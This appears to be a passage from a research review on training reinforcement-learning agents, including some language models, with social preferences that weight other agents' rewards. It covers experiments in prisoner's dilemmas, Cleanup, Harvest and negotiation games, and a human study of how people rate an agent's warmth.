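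The utilitarian agents maximised the sum of both players' payoffs, so they had r = 1. Other agents were selfish, tried to minimise the sum, or followed rules that a mixing matrix cannot express. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times.

With a utilitarian majority, cooperation stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and settled at about 70% after 13,000. Ten of the 16 agents, or 63%, had objectives that favoured cooperating, so few of the others can have switched to cooperating. The selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to about 10%. Selfish agents also mostly defected when they were the majority.

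A majority of agents that wanted equal payoffs had more influence on the selfish agent, which cooperated almost 40% of the time among them. These agents cooperated only about 40% of the time themselves. Utilitarians, by contrast, learned to cooperate even with defectors, which gives a selfish partner little reason to change.

In general, selfish and antisocial agents earned more than prosocial ones. The lowest earners were agents that were penalized for defecting against someone who had just cooperated. They learned to choose known defectors as partners to avoid the penalty, and the defectors exploited them. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour self-sabotaging. A preference that produces cooperation between fixed partners can therefore backfire when agents choose whom to play with.

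### Language models trained on summed rewards

Researchers have also begun to give language models social preferences, though usually not by training them on mixed rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the choices that a selfish or a moral player would make in a prisoner's dilemma and fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate them. This avoids credit assignment, but it only works if someone can calculate those choices first. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) conditions models on a social value orientation to make them behave more like people.

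Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent to the experiments above in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5, a small 7-billion-parameter model, in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. One values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1, but neither knows which valuation it has until they talk. Each sends a message and then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

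The best outcome for the pair is to give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns 100 points. Since the agents take turns at having the high value, each then averages 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. The researchers trained one group of agents on their own rewards and another on the sum, which is r = 1, and then paired them:

| Agent's training | Reward with a partner trained on the sum | Reward with a partner trained on its own reward |
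| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

Equal weights worked almost perfectly when both agents had them. With a selfish partner, agents with equal weights scored less than the 25 points they would have earned by giving way only when they valued the coins less. They must therefore also have asked for too few coins when they valued them more.

For two owners who each choose how to train an agent, the payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma. An owner gains only 0.7 points by switching to selfish training when the other agent is cooperative, but loses 10 points by keeping cooperative training when the other agent is selfish. Avoiding exploitation is therefore a much stronger reason to choose selfish training than exploiting the other agent. Piche and colleagues tested no weights between r = 0 and r = 1, so their results don't show whether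 a smaller weight would produce cooperation with less exposure to exploitation.

They propose a different remedy, Advantage Alignment, in which the weight on the other agent's reward depends on what has happened so far. The update favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The agents learned to cooperate with each other and to retaliate against greed. They averaged 41.6 points with each other, less than agents trained on the sum of both rewards, but 26.2 with a selfish partner, who got 30.0. A new agent trained to maximise its own reward against them learned to cooperate. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

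## Experiments with hidden, changing or estimated weights

An agent with fixed weights needs to know how much to care about each other agent and what reward each has just received. This information is easy to supply in a simulation but hard to obtain elsewhere. A driver can't observe another driver's reward, and an agent meeting a stranger isn't told whether the stranger is friendly. Researchers have therefore tried hiding the weights from the agents, letting the weights change in response to behaviour, and estimating rewards or weights from agents' actions.

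### Random weights that agents only partly know

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents whose mixing matrix changes with every episode. The program draws each new matrix in three steps:

1. It splits the agents into groups, with every combination of group sizes equally likely. Five agents have seven combinations, from one group of five to five groups of one.
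2. Within each group, it draws every weight at random between 0 and 1, including the weight on an agent's own reward. Weights between groups are zero.
3. It divides each row by its sum, so that the row adds up to one.

The agents see only a noisy version of the matrix. For each entry and each agent observing it, the program draws an uncertainty level between 0 and a set maximum and adds random noise of that size. An agent knows how noisy each of its readings is, but it can be unsure of its own weights, and its partner may know more about them than it does. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, with no mixing and no noise.

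In a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, cooperation becomes dominant when r, the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff relative to its own, reaches 1/2. Two agents share a group in half of the training episodes. If each row of the matrix holds the weights in one agent's objective, an agent's r is above 1/2 in three quarters of those episodes. Agents therefore often meet both partners who have a reason to cooperate and partners who don't.

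The game had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to always defect. Those trained with random weights on others' rewards learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. They still reciprocated in the test, where all of those weights were zero.

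Baker argues that an agent that can't tell friend from foe has to react to what its partner does. Once partners react, even a selfish agent gains by cooperating. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, the agent earns an average of 20 points in this game by always cooperating and 4 by always defecting.

Baker's ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, support this account. When both agents saw the same noisy matrix, they ended up defecting. When they had the same uncertainty levels but separate noise, they cooperated, but often even with defectors. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in a group shared rewards almost equally and knew the matrix exactly. Reciprocity was more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an older version of itself during training, which gave the others more varied partners.

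### Reputations and teams

With three agents, two play each round while the third watches. To test for reputation, Baker kept one agent out of play until the last round, then matched it with a program it had watched but never played. The agent usually defected against a program that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this. In a harder test, an agent cooperated with a partner, which then played against a defector, and Baker checked whether the agent stayed loyal to that partner. Agents favoured the old partner over the defector, but far from reliably.

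Teams appeared in a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy. Each player picks another player or sits out. Two players who pick each other get 2 points each. If a pick isn't returned, the picker loses 2 points and the player picked gains 1. A player can therefore profit from betrayal. If Alice leaves Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still picks Alice, Alice gets 3 points and Bob loses 2. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. With random weights, the agents formed pairs that mostly lasted for the whole episode.

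When Baker filled the entire matrix with random weights instead of drawing the groups first, the teams were less stable. One explanation is that agents trained in small groups learn to look for them. But three of the seven possible combinations of group sizes for five agents include a group of two, the best team size in this game, so the training had already given the agents practice in pairs.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents compete for food that can sustain only two. Agents trained with random weights died less often than selfish ones, and a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker takes this as a sign that the other two had formed a coalition. Agents trained with random weights still did worse than those trained in fixed teams. Training for 1,000 iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. In Cleanup and Harvest, random weights produced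 cooperation with or without uncertainty, so the explanation from the prisoner's dilemma doesn't apply to every game.

### Sharing more with helpful partners

Weights can also depend on how others behave. In the algorithm LASE, from Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, each agent gives away part of its reward at every step. The share that agent i gives to agent j is

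w_ij = (value of j's actual action − value i expected) / ((n − 1) × (value of j's best action − value of j's worst action)).

Each value is agent i's estimate of its own future reward, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Agent i forms the expectation by predicting what agent j sees and how j would act. If the result is negative, the share is zero. Agent i keeps whatever it doesn't give away, so the shares form a budget-balanced mixing matrix that changes from step to step.

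Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to cooperate with probability q. The formula gives agent 2 a share of 1 − q if it cooperates and nothing if it defects. The share for cooperating is therefore largest when agent 1 least expects cooperation, and it falls to zero when agent 1 is certain of it.

This limits how much cooperation the gifts can support. Kong and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2. In a single round with accurate predictions, the gift for cooperating equals the payoff an agent loses by cooperating when both agents cooperate with probability 5/6. The trained agents, who played repeatedly and remembered the previous round, reached a cooperation probability of about 0.93, while selfish learners defected.

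In Coins, LASE agents gave away 22% of their rewards on average. With fixed sharing, they would have had to give away more than a third to make cooperation worthwhile. A gift that depends on behaviour can be smaller because a defector loses it immediately. However, the LASE agents earned less in total than agents trained on the group's reward, in Coins and in a four-agent version of Cleanup.

In one Cleanup run that Kong and colleagues describe in detail, a single agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but it received the most gifts. They report an equality score of 0.80 for LASE, against 0.50 for agents trained on the group's reward. If one of four agents earns nothing, the score can't exceed 0.75, so the LASE figure evidently includes the gifts. The cleaner would have ended up with nothing if the weights had only changed how much agents valued each other's rewards, without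 transferring any reward.

LASE also gave more to a program that always cleaned than to one that never did. When Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to clean. When they instead used an agent trained on the group's reward, that agent did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing. The two groups earned similar totals, so someone who owned only that one agent would have good reason to prefer LASE.

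### Weights that depend on who is ahead

The formula of Wei and colleagues, which combines altruism with fairness, also makes the relative weight change during play. Their paper carries the date 2022 but appeared online in July 2026. With weight α on one's own reward and fairness exponent ρ, the relative weight at any moment is

r = ((1 − α)/α) × (own reward/other's reward)^(1 − ρ).

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues' agents had α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. When both agents earn the same, r is 7/3, so each cares more than twice as much about the other's reward as about its own. If an agent earns twice as much as its partner, r rises to about 4.1, and if it earns half as much, r falls to about 1.3. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to future rewards summed over the episode to avoid judging an agent by a single step.

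Pairs of agents trained in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts fail. The table gives equality scores from 0 to 1 for both cleaning and rewards.

| Objective | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Group's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |
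| Aversion to inequality | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs with the combined objective. With the group's average reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. Maximising the group's average also maximises the total, so those agents must have failed to learn the better arrangement. Fairness may have helped by steering both agents away from fixed roles.

When the parameters were varied separately in Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made rewards and work very unequal. More fairness left the amount of cleaning about the same and divided it more evenly. In Harvest, where rewards were already nearly equal, fairness made little difference. Agents trained on the combined objective earned 0.72 per step there, against 0.58 for agents trained on the group's average reward, but this comparison used a single random seed. The agents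 still need to know each other's rewards.

### Caring about part of a network

Few people care equally about everyone in a large group. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, derive the weights from a network of relationships. In the April 2026 study, each agent's objective is

own reward + α × (direct neighbours' rewards) + β × (rewards of neighbours in the same triangle) + ω × (rewards of neighbours on a shortest path to the most central agent).

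The most central agent is the one that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other agents. In each experiment, one of the three parameters is 1 and the others are 0, so an agent has r = 1 towards the neighbours it cares about and r = 0 towards everyone else. The groups had 5, 7, 9 or 20 agents, and the results below held across the networks that Gao and Ventresca analysed in detail.

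| Whom agents care about | What happened in Cleanup |
| --- | --- |
| Direct neighbours | A best-connected agent cleaned the most and earned the least |
| Neighbours in the same triangle | Some members of triangles cleaned, and agents outside triangles never did |
| Neighbours on the way to the most central agent | The most central agents collected apples and hardly cleaned |

In the star network, four outer agents each connect only to a hub, and the hub's behaviour depended on the direction of concern. When everyone cared about direct neighbours, the hub cared about all five agents, while each outer agent cared only about itself and the hub. The hub then did nothing but clean in all five runs. When agents cared about neighbours on the way to the most central agent, the outer agents cared about the hub, but the hub cared only about itself and did almost no cleaning. In the mixing matrix,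 an agent with many weights in its own column works for others, and an agent whose reward appears in many columns benefits from their work.

In Harvest, agents can also fire a beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from any agent it hits. When agents cared about direct neighbours, the best-connected ones in most five-agent networks fired often and earned little. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment of agents who take too many apples. But hitting a neighbour lowers the shooter's own objective by 51 points, more than the 48 that an average selfish agent earned in a whole episode. They counted shots but not targets, so their data can't distinguish punishment from missed shots or poor learning.

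### Judging others' rewards by one's own

All these network preferences require agents to know their neighbours' rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), agents see one another's observations and actions during training, but never their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own observations and actions. It then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what reward it would have received in that agent's place.

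The agent can use these estimates in an ordinary social preference. The experiments covered three:

- Benevolence adds α times the others' average estimated reward to the agent's own.
- Social value orientation adds a mix of the agent's own reward and the others' average, set by an angle.
- Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for being behind others and another for being ahead of them.

An agent can add the social term to its reward, or leave its reward unchanged and use the term to decide which of its actions to reinforce. Benevolence generally worked better when it decided which actions to reinforce. Inequity aversion worked only as part of the reward, where being ahead lowers the agent's return and so gives it a reason to change.

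The simplest test was Escape Room, where at least half the agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before the others can leave through a door and earn 10 points each. With five agents, the highest possible total is 17, from three agents at the lever and two at the door. Selfish agents never pulled the lever. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

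In a five-agent Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the poorest agent got none. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer and divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also did better than inequity-averse agents with true rewards, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of estimating rewards, because the agents with estimated rewards also used a forecast of each agent's future reward. The forecast kept them from treating a cleaner as badly off just before new apples grew.

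True rewards had a clearer advantage over estimated ones in Commons Harvest. Benevolent agents using estimated rewards earned twice as much as selfish agents but less than benevolent agents using true rewards. The reward model was least accurate in this game, partly because the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned.

The forecast became harmful when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map. An inequity-averse agent then reacted to reward gaps that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. Adding the forecast to agents with true rewards had the same effect. Benevolent agents that used estimates only to reinforce actions continued to cooperate.

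The method is most accurate when everyone values the same things equally. In another Clean Up test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points and the rest at 1. An agent that values apples at 1 credits everyone else with 1 point per apple, so it gives high-value agents half the intended weight. A high-value agent gives low-value agents twice the intended weight. The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly than agents with true rewards, at a similar total, but neither group divided apples according to who valued them more.

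### Telling altruism from taste

The reverse problem is to work out the weights from what agents do. Suppose someone always cooperates in the running prisoner's dilemma. They may have r = 1/2, so that the other player's gain of 3 points is worth 1.5 to them, more than the 1 point they lose by cooperating. Or they may be selfish but enjoy cooperating itself, as much as they would enjoy 1.5 points. More play with the same partner can't distinguish these explanations, but play with a new partner who gains only 1 point from cooperation can. The altruist values that gain at half a point and defects, while the person who enjoys cooperating keeps cooperating.

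Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

r_i + (λ_i/(n − 1)) × (sum of the others' rewards).

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and λ_i its altruism, so the relative weight is λ_i/(n − 1). The model also assumes that agents know one another's rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, and that each agent's own reward depends only on its own action and the state of the game.

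Within one group, altruism and selfishness with a different reward are equivalent explanations of an agent's behaviour. If a partner earns an average of m(s) in state s, an altruist with reward r_i and weight λ behaves like a selfish agent with reward r_i + λm(s). In another group, m(s) is usually different, so a selfish agent would need a different reward to match the altruist's behaviour.

By the theorem, an observer can recover every agent's altruism exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups. In a two-player game, three agents can be enough if every pair plays. The groups are different enough if the difference in the partners' behaviour changes how the agent's actions affect what happens next. If the partners in both groups behave identically, the second group adds no information.

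The proof also assumes that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and that the observer knows how often they do so. The same rewards can produce several such equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt with few mistakes, contrary to what Villin and Dimitrakakis state. The identification argument still holds, because it requires only that the observed behaviour be one of these equilibria.

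They developed a practical method that first estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards and weights that make this behaviour nearly optimal. A more direct method assumes the equilibrium from the start. In the following comparison, each method received the same amount of data, from either one group or several. Random guessing would give an error of 1.

| Test | Several groups | One group |
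| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism in random three-player games, behaviour first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism in random three-player games, direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Altruism in a cooking game, behaviour first | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Own rewards in the cooking game, behaviour first | 0.016 | 0.225 |

The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, probably because the simulated agents played the equilibrium it assumes. It was less robust with four players.

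In the cooking game, three simulated chefs, all selfish or slightly spiteful, worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimated rewards to build a partner with any chosen level of altruism. When the estimates came from all three pairs, partners designed to be more altruistic reliably helped the other chef more. An existing method that used data from one pair failed to separate spite from taste, and its partners sometimes did more harm as their intended altruism rose. The test used a small kitchen with known rules and simulated chefs, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on people, whose altruism often depends on whom they are with.

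### How people judge an agent's concern for others

People form their own estimates of an agent's attitude. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, 501 participants played Coins with trained agents for money. The researchers varied two things:

- The agent's target angle was either 0° (selfish) or 45° (equal rewards).
- The agent either played normally or had a 50% chance of replacing each chosen action, which made it clumsy.

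Selfish agents took coins of either colour, while agents with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each of the four agents, and rated the agent after each round. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer and the clumsy agents as less competent, so people could detect an agent's concern for others from its behaviour alone.

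Participants preferred the 45° agents to the selfish ones. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one, perhaps because a clumsy opponent takes fewer of their coins. They liked an agent better if it seemed warmer and slightly less if it seemed more competent. Ratings of warmth and competence explained 44% of the variation in preferences, while the participant's score explained 36%. Some participants wrote that they felt guilty about taking points from a generous agent, and others were angry at the selfish ones.

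A second study, with 99 people, added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin so that nobody could lose points. The preferences were similar, but the score now explained only 21% of the variation and the ratings 50%. This may be partly due to the rule change. Taking a coin of the other player's colour lowered the pair's total by 1 in the first study but raised it by 3 in the second, so selfish play hurt the score less.

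The third study tested whether people would act on these preferences. Each of 301 participants played one round with a single agent under the new rules and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The odds of choosing the agent roughly doubled with each point of perceived warmth, while perceived competence made no clear difference. People who can choose their partners may therefore favor agents that put weight on their outcomes, which would give an agent's owner a reason to increase that weight. The study compared only two target angles, so it can't show how much weight is enough to affect people's choices.
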